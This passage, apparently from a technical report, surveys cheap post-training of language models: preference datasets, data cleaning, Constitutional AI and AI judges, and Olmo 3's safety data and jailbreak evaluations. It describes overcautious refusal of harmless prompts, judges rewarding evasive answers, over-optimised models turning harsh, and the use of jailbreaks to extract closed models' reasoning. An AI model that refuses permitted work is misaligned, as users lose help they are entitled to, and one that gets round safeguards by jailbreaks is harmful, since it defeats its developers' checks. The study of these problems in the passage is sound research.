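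Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this approach can work with other models' answers. They used HelpSteer3 to turn Meta's Llama 3.3 70B into reward models, then used those to train Llama 3.3. None of the 17 models that wrote the dataset's answers was a Llama model. With the reward model trained on the English data, Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. An older reward model from the HelpSteer2 project, whose preference dataset has only 9,125 items, raised it to 80.7. The older model also used different prompts in training, so the gap isn't due only to the amount of data.

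Model judges scored these tests, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare HelpSteer3 with new labels on Llama's own answers. Still, the example company could reasonably start with the free data and a reward model built from its own 32-billion-parameter model. This would also let the team find the faults in its pipeline before paying a vendor for labels.

Collecting preference data carefully doesn't remove every bias. Wang and colleagues' English reward model scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. A company that trains against this reward model without correcting for length may end up with a wordier model.

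### Buying fewer comparisons

A company that pays for labels can try to get more from each one, for example by choosing which pairs people see. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) had a model write three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. The method picks 50 pairs for labelling, trains the model on them with DPO, and repeats the process with new answers from the updated model, so every comparison is on-policy.

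The method looks for pairs that would teach the model something new. For each pair it computes

g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

where r is DPO's implicit score for an answer and ∇r is the direction in which training would change the model to raise that score. It then ranks the pairs by

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where the matrix V records the directions that earlier choices already cover. A pair ranks high if g is large and unlike anything chosen before. The calculation would be enormous for a full model, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for low-rank adapters and compress each to 8,192 numbers.

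On three models with two to seven billion parameters, this selection generally beat random choice and two rival methods. One rival did worse than random choice on Llama 2, so a poor selection rule can waste money. In these experiments, a reward model trained on earlier human judgements supplied the labels in place of people, and a reward model also scored the results. Real labellers are less consistent, and Lin and colleagues expect selection to matter less with very noisy data and with larger models. In one Llama test, their method had lost most of its advantage by the last round.

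The method also fits poorly with the way vendors work. It retrains the model after every 50 labels, while a six-week contract has only six deliveries. To get 50,000 comparisons in that time, the example company would have to choose more than 8,000 pairs at once for each delivery, using a model that hasn't been trained on any of them.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow a system from chess tournaments, in which players with similar results meet in the next round. If p is the estimated probability that one answer beats another, their method favours pairs with a high value of

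p × (1 − p)

The product of the two sides' chances of winning is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance. The usual approach, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than the tournament did with fewer than 2,500, which is about 86% fewer.

The 86% saving was measured in a simulation of 100 items with hidden scores, without human labellers or language models. A set of 100 items has only 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 comparisons means judging each pair three or four times on average. Preference datasets usually have a few answers to each of many thousands of prompts, and two answers are too few for a tournament. The method might help a company that wants to rank many answers to the same prompt, but the simulation is weak evidence of how much it would cut the cost of ordinary preference data.

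Better evidence supports cleaning data after purchase. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets by training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned versions. The most consistent method scores both answers in each pair with six public reward models. If more than half of the reward models score the rejected answer higher, the developer either removes the pair or reverses its label. Yeh and Li compared the methods by scoring the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

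| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, but reversing their labels made three of them worse. Yeh and Li read 50 of those pairs in HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label doesn't help.

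Even the best method can make a model worse, so it needs testing first. With a different training algorithm, CPO, removing suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 cut the score from 6.92 to 4.31. Two other methods let the user set the share of data to remove, and Yeh and Li found that 20% to 30% generally worked best. If the example company had bought 50,000 comparisons, it would delete 10,000 to 15,000 of them, worth $10,000 to $150,000.

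Rejecting poor prompts before anyone labels the answers would be cheaper. One of the 13 methods comes close to this by using a model to tag the topics and intentions in each prompt, then keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. It doesn't use the labels, so a company could run it before ordering them. On three of the four datasets, Llama 3 8B scored higher with those 6,000 prompts than with the full set, although the gain on HelpSteer2 was negligible. At Lambert's prices, 6,000 comparisons cost $6,000 to $60,000. But the result carried over less well to other models. The score of Microsoft's small phi-2 model fell from 5.63 to 4.38 on Anthropic-HH.

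Companies with a popular product can also collect preferences from their own users. Lambert describes chat services that show two answers side by side or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These judgements cost little and are on-policy, because they concern the company's own model, but they are noisy. In Lambert's example from ChatGPT, the two answers were so similar that a preference for either would mean little.

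### How little of it concerns safety

HelpSteer3 contains almost no safety data, by design. Before labelling began, Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts and answers with harmful or illegal content, profanity, stereotypes or personal information. This also protected the labellers, which is one reason the team foresaw no particular risks to them. The dataset can teach a model which of two explanations is clearer, but it has few, if any, examples of when to refuse a request for help with a crime.

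Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 88% or more on the safety part of the RM-Bench test. Much of this probably comes from Llama 3.3, the model they were built on, which Meta had already trained for safety. Malik and colleagues found that abilities from earlier post-training seem to carry over into reward models. A company that starts from a base model without such training may not get the same result.

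Other public datasets do cover safety. PKU-SafeRLHF is mostly about harmful requests, and Anthropic-HH includes comparisons of how harmful two answers are. But a preference label only marks the better of two answers, and both may be dangerous. Lambert writes that models can still learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are wrong. But Yeh and Li argue that training on pairs in which both answers suggest harmful behaviour makes alignment worse. Their results on PKU-SafeRLHF fit that view, since removing suspect pairs helped most there and reversing labels cut the score by half. However, they didn't test pairs with two harmful answers separately, so other faults in the data could explain the difference.

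The example company could use HelpSteer3 for general quality and spend its labelling money on safety. At $10 each, 5,000 comparisons of its own model's answers to risky requests would cost $50,000, or 2.5% of its budget. That order is a tenth the size of the contract Lambert calls small, and vendors fill large orders first.

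## Training on AI feedback and its dependence on stronger models

A company waiting on a data vendor can instead have a language model compare the answers, and the labels then cost almost nothing. But the model being trained picks up the judge model's biases, and many of the best judge models belong to companies that limit what their customers may train.

### From written principles to a trained model

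Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 short principles for judging answers and had models apply them. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, later repeated the method on a small model. In one of Zhang's prompts, a user remarks that robbing a bank must take nerves of steel and asks who the most effective robbers were. The training then goes through six steps:

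1. The model answers. It lists famous robbers, starting with John Dillinger.
2. The developer picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model finds nothing offensive, but notes that "most effective" hints at admiration for criminals.
3. The model revises the answer. The new version stresses how serious the crime is and adds that a clever scheme never justified it.
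4. The developer repeats this for thousands of prompts and trains the model to imitate the revised answers.
5. The retrained model answers each prompt twice, and a judge model picks the better answer by another principle, such as choosing the less toxic or biased one. Here one answer claimed that naming the robbers would take too much research. The other called robbery a serious crime and said that success was no reason to celebrate it.
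6. The judge's choices become preference data, and training continues as it would with human labels. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning, while Zhang used DPO.

The judge in Zhang's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, picked the answer with the excuse. That answer is harmless but evasive, since the model had already named the robbers in step 1. A principle that covers only harmfulness can reward such evasion. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its objections, and found that rewording the principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help.

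"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. With four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt, the models wrote about 1.6 million passages before the comparisons began. A smaller developer could use fewer rounds, because the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. It should probably keep the criticism step, because small models' revisions were less harmful when they criticised the answer first, although large models revised about as well without it.

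The principles take little work to produce. Bai and colleagues found that adding more of them did not significantly change harmlessness scores, and *C3AI* (2025) cut a list of 58 principles to 15 and still had an effective constitution. Developers can also borrow principles. *Statutory AI* (2026) has a model criticise its answers using articles of a penal code. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the developers of the Swiss model Apertus used a similar approach with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

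Bai and colleagues' original method used AI labels only for harmlessness and still relied on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At $1 to $10 each, those comparisons would cost the example company $135,000 to $1.35 million. The company could instead use Nvidia's free HelpSteer3 data for helpfulness, since the AI labels would cover the safety questions that HelpSteer3 lacks.

### The price of a label

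Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent, so 50,000 would cost under $500, less than a hundredth of the price of human labels.

The gap was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues) put the price of a label at six cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a human. The six cents covered reading each pair twice, once in each order, and writing a sentence or two of reasoning. A Reddit post and two summaries came to only about 300 words together, so comparing long answers would cost more. But even at six cents per label, the example company would pay only $3,000 for 50,000 labels.

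Low prices also make it practical for a developer to revise its principles. If the example company rewrites one, it can relabel the whole dataset within days. With human labellers, it would need a new contract and another round of calibration.

### How good the judge must be

Lambert writes that GPT-4 was the first model reliable enough to supervise other models' training, and that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were not. To measure how judging improves with model size, Lee and colleagues asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 which of two summaries was better, then swapped the order and asked again.

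| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Pairs where it chose the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 56% |

An earlier project found that human labellers agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs, so the largest model did about as well as another person would. The smallest model often chose by position rather than by the summaries' content. When it stuck to one position, it chose the second summary 99% of the time.

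Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the two readings:

p = ½ (p₁ + p₂)

p is the average of p₁, the probability that the judge gives a particular summary when it comes first, and p₂, the probability when it comes second. If a judge always gives 90% to whichever summary comes second, p is 50% and the label favours neither. Averaging removes this false preference but can't recover a real one. With the smallest judge, more than half the labels would carry little information.

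They then trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on labels from the largest. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for a model trained on human labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of both gains came from raters preferring longer summaries. After correcting for length, the figures were 59% and 61%. On conversations designed to provoke harm, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training.

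The models are old and the texts are short, but the comparison is still fair because people judged the results. It also gives some hope to developers without a strong judge. When the smallest model supplied the labels itself, raters preferred the trained model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. In a variant without a reward model, the smallest model scored answers directly during training, and raters preferred the result 66% of the time on ordinary helpful conversations. But Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a small judge can recognise a harmful answer, which may require knowledge that a small model lacks.

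A judge also has to apply the principles it is given. *Reflect* (2026) reports that one model sometimes based its feedback on principles probably left over from its earlier training, such as general helpfulness, instead of the constitution in its instructions. Rewriting the prompts mostly solved this. A developer whose policy differs from the judge's defaults, such as one building a tool for security researchers, should check for this problem.

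### A small model that criticised itself

Anthropic's main model had 52 billion parameters. Zhang, working as a single author, ran the method on Meta's Llama 3 8B, which suggests how accessible it has become. Zhang first taught the base model to follow instructions using a dataset of GPT-4 answers. The model then wrote, criticised and revised its own answers to harmful prompts, which produced 10,000 training examples. GPT-4o supplied about 5,000 comparisons for DPO, which would cost less than $50 at Lambert's price.

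The model became safer but less useful. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by a full point, compared with 0.2 points in the first.

Some answers also ended in a loop, with the model repeatedly thanking the user, offering further help and wishing them a great day with a smiley. Zhang traced this to the revisions that the model had written and was then trained on, many of which contained repeated emojis.

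Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an ability that emerges only in larger models. One experiment can't establish that, because Zhang didn't run the same recipe on a larger model, and Anthropic's experiment differed in more than model size. Bai and colleagues started from a model already trained on human feedback, and they mixed ordinary helpful conversations into both stages. Zhang describes only harmful prompts in these stages, which could explain some of the lost helpfulness. The endless goodbyes also look like the end-marker fault described earlier, in which a model never learns to stop, and Zhang doesn't report checking for it.

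Lambert calls the general fear of collapse outdated. He says collapse mostly affects developers who train one model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and that they can avoid it by removing duplicates, filtering for quality and mixing in human data or answers from several models. Zhang also recommends cleaning the revisions, perhaps with a stronger model, but didn't test this. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* still cites the experiment as evidence that the method can make smaller models collapse.

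Zhang's project relied on OpenAI's models for the first training examples and the final comparisons. The small model was used without them only for the criticisms and revisions in between, which Zhang blames for the collapse. The example company's model is four times as large and probably more robust, but the company's engineers should still read a few hundred revisions before training on them.

### Errors that every label shares

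Human labellers make many mistakes, but different people make different ones. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates, that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data.

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, and a careless labelling process reverses 20% of the labels at random. The better answer still wins 68% of the comparisons, and with enough labels a reward model will learn to rank it first. Now suppose a judge adds a bonus b to the score of any answer written in its own style. Given two equally good answers, it will pick the one in that style with probability

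σ(b)

which is 62% if b is 0.5. Buying 50,000 labels instead of 1,000 only measures that 62% more precisely. The reward model learns that the style is worth points, and reinforcement learning then produces more of it.

Lambert cites research showing that models used as judges favour their own output. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that judges also favour long answers. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help with either bias, because an answer's source and length are the same in both positions.

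When Bai and colleagues trained too hard against a reward model built partly from AI labels, some models became overly harsh with users. Others added stock reassurance to most answers to harmful prompts, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the AI judge that produced the labels reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The team got better behaviour by moving these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, which weakens the influence of every label, including the wrong ones.

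A bias that models share is hard to notice if a similar model also grades the result. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports using AI to build the scoring criteria, write the questions and candidate answers, score the answers, state preferences and evaluate the trained model's behaviour. This is practical for a small team, but if one family of models fills all these roles, a preference for its own style would raise the final score and look like progress. Lee and colleagues warn about bias in medicine, law and employment in particular, where they think trained human experts should remain the standard.

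### Human labels where they matter most

A developer can use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels. Xia and colleagues propose a way to do this with DPO. On the pairs that have both kinds of label, they calculate the DPO loss twice, once with each. The average difference estimates how far the judge's errors distort the training, and they subtract it from the loss on the full set:

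corrected loss = L_AI − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓᵢ(AI label) − ℓᵢ(human label)]

Here L_AI is the average loss on the AI-labelled data, n is the number of pairs that people have labelled, and ℓᵢ is the loss on pair i. The weight wᵢ adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model.

In their main tests, Xia and colleagues took datasets of human preferences, reversed 40% of the labels to imitate a poor judge, and restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the labels, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, stood in for people. The table shows how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

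| Test | Mixed labels, no correction | With correction | All labels correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels reversed | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels reversed | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The last row is the most relevant to a real developer because it tests a real judge, which errs in a consistent direction, rather than labels reversed at random. The correction closed much less of the gap in that test. Even there, no people were involved, and the model that stood in for them also graded the result.

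For the example company, human labels for a fifth of 50,000 pairs would cost $10,000 to $100,000. A better judge would reduce this cost. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the part that depends on the number of human labels, n, grows with √(ν/n), where ν is how often the judge disagrees with people. If disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels give the same bound.

Using HelpSteer3 as the human sample would cost the company nothing, but the answers in that dataset came from 17 other models. The company would have to estimate how likely each of those models was to write each answer, and errors in these estimates weaken the correction. It can avoid this problem by collecting labels on its own model's answers.

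Another approach is to have people label only the difficult pairs. Lambert cites *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues (2025) among the studies finding that the best mix gives hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. *RLTHF* (2025) finds the hard cases by having a model label everything and training a reward model on those labels. The developer uses the reward model's scores to identify labels that are probably wrong. People check these, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* claims the quality of full human labelling for less than half the human work. Choosing the pairs seems to matter, because Lee and colleagues got no benefit from simply adding AI labels to a human-labelled dataset.

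The two approaches need different samples. Xia and colleagues estimate the judge's average error from randomly chosen pairs. If the company sends people only the pairs that are hard for the judge, it will overestimate that error and overcorrect. It would need to reserve some of its budget for human labeling for randomly chosen pairs.

### Permission to train on a judge's output

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to many of the strongest judge models, and all three have restricted the use of their services to develop competing models. The wording differs between products and changes over time, so a developer has to check the terms for the service it is buying. The example company may find it difficult to determine what counts as competing. A model that answers one manufacturer's customers seems unlikely to count, but a general assistant sold to the public might.

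The restriction is part of a wider argument about distillation, which in everyday use means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Frontier developers have good commercial reasons to object, because they pay for the research and a rival can get much of the result for the price of ordinary use. According to Lambert, closed services have stopped returning their models' full reasoning, and some developers have responded by using jailbreaks to recover it, a practice he calls controversial.

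Lambert takes the other side of the argument. In *The distillation panic*, an essay from May 2026, he warned that a hasty reaction to the frontier laboratories' "fear-based messaging" could harm the wider AI ecosystem. In February he had asked how much of the progress of Chinese open models comes from distilling frontier models. If most of that progress is their developers' own, strict rules on distillation would do little to slow them and would still take a cheap source of training data away from everyone else.

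Preference labels transfer much less information from the stronger model than other kinds of distillation do. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so 50,000 labels amount to at most about six kilobytes. By comparison, Stanford's Alpaca dataset, an early collection of model-written answers, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens of text. A developer that buys only labels isn't copying the judge model's answers, but the labels are still output from the service, and a broadly worded clause in its terms could cover them.

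Even with permission, the company depends on a product it doesn't control. Lee and colleagues note that their results may not be exactly reproducible, because Google may change the PaLM 2 models it offers. A company that relabels its data after such a change may find that its new model behaves differently and be unable to trace why. A closed judge may also refuse to process the harmful answers that a safety dataset must include, much as closed models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its own break-in.

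### Open-weight judges

A downloaded judge never changes, and no provider can cut off access to it. The company still has to read the licence, since some open-weight models come with their own conditions.

Capability is no longer the main obstacle. Lambert's threshold for a usable judge is a model about as capable as GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, but a judge with 30 billion parameters fits on a single H100. At one comparison a second, a speed assumed for illustration, it would take 28 hours to judge 50,000 pairs twice, once in each order. That would cost about $111 at $4 per chip-hour.

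The accuracy of labels from open-weight models is less certain. Xia and colleagues compared several of these models and found that Qwen3-30B agreed with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 62% of dialogue pairs, and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 78% of summary pairs. These figures don't measure how often any of the models would agree with a person. Two models that both favour long answers will often agree even when both are wrong. Xia and colleagues were also surprised to find that Qwen3-1.7B gave good labels for summaries, so a model's size isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy either.

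Developers have also released models built specifically for judging, such as Prometheus. Lambert finds that few published training recipes use them, because frontier models are already good at judging. He makes an exception for tasks that depend on private data. A bank with its own rules on what staff may tell customers might gain from training a judge, but the example company probably wouldn't.

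Some methods give the judge an easier task. Lambert describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5, a successor to the model it built on Moonshot's Kimi. A judge checks the model's work against a list of common programming errors and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model then learns to continue as it would have with the hint, but without seeing it. The judge only has to spot a known mistake, because the model produces the better answer. A safety team could try the same with a list of unwanted behaviors, though it would have to know them in advance.

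The example company can measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it. Having people label 400 randomly chosen pairs of its own model's answers would cost $400 to $4,000 and show how often the judge agrees with them, to within about four percentage points. The company should also look separately at pairs in which the worse answer is longer or closer to the judge's own style, because a judge could score 78% overall and still get most of those wrong.

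## Open training recipes and their safety data

A small company can copy an open post-training recipe instead of assembling its own from separate methods. An open recipe consists of the training examples, code and settings behind a finished model. Ai2, a Seattle non-profit, published a recipe called Tülu 3 in 2024 and a larger one, Olmo 3, in late 2025. Both include a mix of safety data that anyone can download.

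### What Ai2 released

Tülu 3 covers only post-training, and Ai2 applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Olmo 3 also covers pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data for every stage, the model after each stage, the training and filtering code, the tests and the training logs. A company can start at any stage, for instance by taking the model from just before preference tuning and redoing only that step with its own data.

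Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, is much cheaper to repeat than Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Supervised training of the smaller Instruct model used 3.4 billion tokens, compared with about 45 billion for Think. At the speed of the 32-billion-parameter Think run, 3.4 billion tokens would take about 690 chip-hours, or $2,800 at $4 per chip-hour. Ai2 starts Instruct from a partly trained Think model, which raised average scores by 3.3 points in one experiment. The example company can also download that model if it is willing to build on Olmo.

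### Three safety datasets

The Instruct recipe takes its safety examples from three public datasets.

| Dataset | Supervised examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| All safety data | 110,295 | 26,671 |
| Full Instruct mix | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |
| Safety share | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Examples of using software tools outnumber the supervised safety examples by two to one. The reinforcement learning stage has no safety category. Its 171,950 prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, although some chat prompts come from Tülu 3's training set and may concern safety.

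CoCoNot covers when a model should decline a request, including for reasons other than danger. Language models generated its examples from a list of request types drawn up by its developers. The list includes questions nobody can answer, requests missing essential information, and tasks the model has no means of doing. For instance, a model trained on these examples should admit that it can't open a file instead of inventing the contents.

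WildGuardMix comes from the project that built WildGuard, a classifier that labels prompts and answers as harmful or harmless and detects refusals. The dataset combines synthetic prompts with requests from real conversations. Some prompts state the request directly, while others hide it inside a jailbreak, so the training data covers the same kinds of harm in both forms.

WildJailbreak concentrates on tricks that disguise harmful requests. Its developers collected tricks that people had used on chatbots in real conversations, then had models combine them into new attacks. The dataset pairs these with harmless prompts that use the same tricks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper behind the dataset, used a keyword filter in its training experiments to remove stock refusals, such as answers that begin "I apologize, but", from the general chat data. Otherwise the model might have learned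 contradictory ways of refusing. A company that adds WildJailbreak to its old chat data should probably do the same.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are included in the safety data to stop the model from learning a shortcut. If every training prompt that contains "kill" ends in a refusal, the model can do well in training by refusing any prompt with that word. It will then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop. Adding harmless prompts with the same word makes the shortcut fail, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that contrasting prompts like those in CoCoNot helped prevent such refusals.

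Models trained on the same safety prompts won't necessarily behave the same way, because the answers may differ. For Think, Ai2 kept Tülu 3's safety prompts but had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers. For Instruct, it replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. After supervised training, the 32-billion-parameter Think model averaged 64.8 on Ai2's safety tests and the Instruct model averaged 92.1, even though their safety prompts came from the same three datasets. R1's answers may be part of the reason, since a smaller model trained on R1's output scored only 63.6, but the two recipes also differ in most of their other data.

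In Ai2's experiments, safety data didn't consistently reduce capability. *Tulu 3* found that removing it left most other skills about the same. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 safety examples to a base of 100,000 others. The average on general tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9 in the Think experiment and fell from 29.0 to 27.0 in the Instruct one, where the coding score dropped by nine points. Instruction-following data lowered the coding score by almost as much. In a third experiment, leaving safety prompts out of the preference data lowered the general average from 54.3 to 51.0. These are small trial runs with far more safety data than the 5% in the final mix, so an effect of a point or two is hard to tell from noise.

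### How Olmo 3 scores

Ai2's safety average combines six tests. Five mainly use harmful requests, some plain and some written as jailbreaks. The sixth, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording. One of the five, WildJailbreak-Test, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written like jailbreaks. The table gives separate results for these two groups because the average doesn't show the difference between them.

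| Model | Safety average | Harmful jailbreaks refused | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 89.5 | 60.5% | 98.8% |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 88.5 | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | 85.8 | 40.2% | 98.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 84.2 | 50.3% | 99.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 83.6 | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 82.7 | 47.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.2 | 22.6% | 99.6% |
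| Qwen 3 32B, not thinking | 81.6 | 25.7% | 99.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 77.1 | 50.9% | 93.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4 | 39.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 69.0 | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 68.8 | 25.6% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 17.4% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B (distilled) | 63.6 | 13.7% | 99.2% |

Olmo 3.1 Instruct has the highest average, ahead of open-weight models from Alibaba and Google, both of which have far more money than Ai2. It still failed to refuse about four in ten of the harmful jailbreaks.

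K2-V2, another model with published training data, comes a close second by refusing nearly every prompt that looks like a jailbreak, including 94% of the harmless ones. Those harmless prompts make up half of one of the six tests, so refusing them lowered K2-V2's average by only about eight points. A customer who writes fiction or teaches security would find the model close to useless for that work.

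Olmo also has an advantage because two of the six tests come from the same projects as its training data, and the WildGuard classifier grades most of the six. Ai2 removed training examples that overlapped heavily with test questions, but examples in a similar style remain. Olmo's lead is smaller on tests from other projects. On StrongReject, which has 37 jailbreak techniques and a different grader, Olmo scored 91.7 and Qwen 3 VL Instruct scored 90.2. On DoAnythingNow, a test built around one famous jailbreak, both Qwen 3 VL Instruct and Qwen 3 without thinking did slightly better than Olmo.

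One of Ai2's additional tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, gives models higher scores for knowing less. It consists of factual questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Ai2 reports the percentage that a model gets wrong. Apertus looks safer than Olmo 3.1 Instruct on this test, with 44.2% against 33.5%, but it is also much weaker at mathematics, reasoning and code.

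The improvement from Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think is harder to explain. Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning on the same data, which has no safety category, and the share of harmful jailbreaks the model refused nearly tripled. A language model scored the chat answers during this stage and may have given refusals higher scores. A company that copied the recipe but stopped training early to save money would have got a much less safe model.

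The ten safety tests cover only part of what a company would want to know before release. Olmo 3 Instruct trains on 227,579 examples of tool use, but none of the tests checks for deception, tool misuse, or whether the model would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The training data also includes about 100,000 multilingual examples, but the safety tests are in English. A company selling a Spanish-speaking agent would have to find or build tests for most of its risks.

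### How preference tuning weakened refusals

Olmo 3.1 Instruct refused 83.5% of harmful jailbreaks after supervised training. Preference tuning cut this to 51.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 60.5%. Some of this loss came with a benefit, since the share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model answered rose from 86.9% to 98.8%. In the seven-billion-parameter version, refusals of harmful jailbreaks fell at both later stages, from 80.9% to 72.5% and then to 69.1%.

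The way Ai2 labelled the preference data could explain part of the drop. For many pairs, Ai2 labelled an answer from Qwen 3 32B as better and one from Qwen 3 0.6B as worse without comparing them, on the theory that a consistent gap in quality is enough to learn from. This works well for mathematics, but Qwen 3 32B refused only about a quarter of the harmful jailbreaks in Ai2's own tests. If it wrote the preferred answers to WildJailbreak prompts, many of them probably gave well-written help with something harmful. Ettinger and colleagues didn't test this explanation by retraining.

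Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran that test on the previous model, OLMo 2. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that preference tuning had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. One prompt asked for something harmful to say when yelling at one's parents, in no more than 50 words. Before preference tuning, the model almost never complied with such prompts. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time across 120 prompts with 100 answers each. The tuned model still nearly always refused the same requests without the formatting instruction, which is how ordinary safety tests would present them.

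Their method compares the model's activations. For each preference pair, they ran the prompt with each answer through the model as it was before preference tuning and took the difference in average activations:

v_pair = a(prompt, accepted answer) − a(prompt, rejected answer)

This gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They did the same for the change in behaviour, using prompts where the model had refused before preference tuning and complied after it:

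v_change = a(prompt, new answer) − a(prompt, old answer)

The cosine similarity of the two vectors is close to 1 when a training pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour and negative when it pushes the other way. Xiao and Aranguri first used this comparison without looking for a particular behaviour. They grouped several hundred real user prompts and training pairs by similarity and read the groups. One group showed the model learning to put titles in bold, another to give longer replies to greetings, and a third to comply with harmful requests that came with detailed instructions.

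They then averaged the vectors from 150 examples of the harmful behaviour and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs against the average. In many of the top pairs, the prompt was harmful, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them by a rubric, and for these prompts GPT-4o wrongly scored the compliant answer higher.

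To check that the pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the preference tuning.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% | 72.0% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs removed | 2.86% | 72.9% |
| Labels of those 30,000 pairs reversed | 1.66% | 68.2% |
| All pairs from the four worst source models removed | 1.17% | 74.2% |

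Reversing labels reduced the harm more than removing the pairs, but it lowered mathematics scores by about four points. Reversing 30,000 random labels lowered them by the same amount, so a list that long must include many correctly labeled pairs. Removing all data from four source models, which a variant of the ranking had identified, worked best and did not reduce any measured capability. It is also the easiest repair for a small team.

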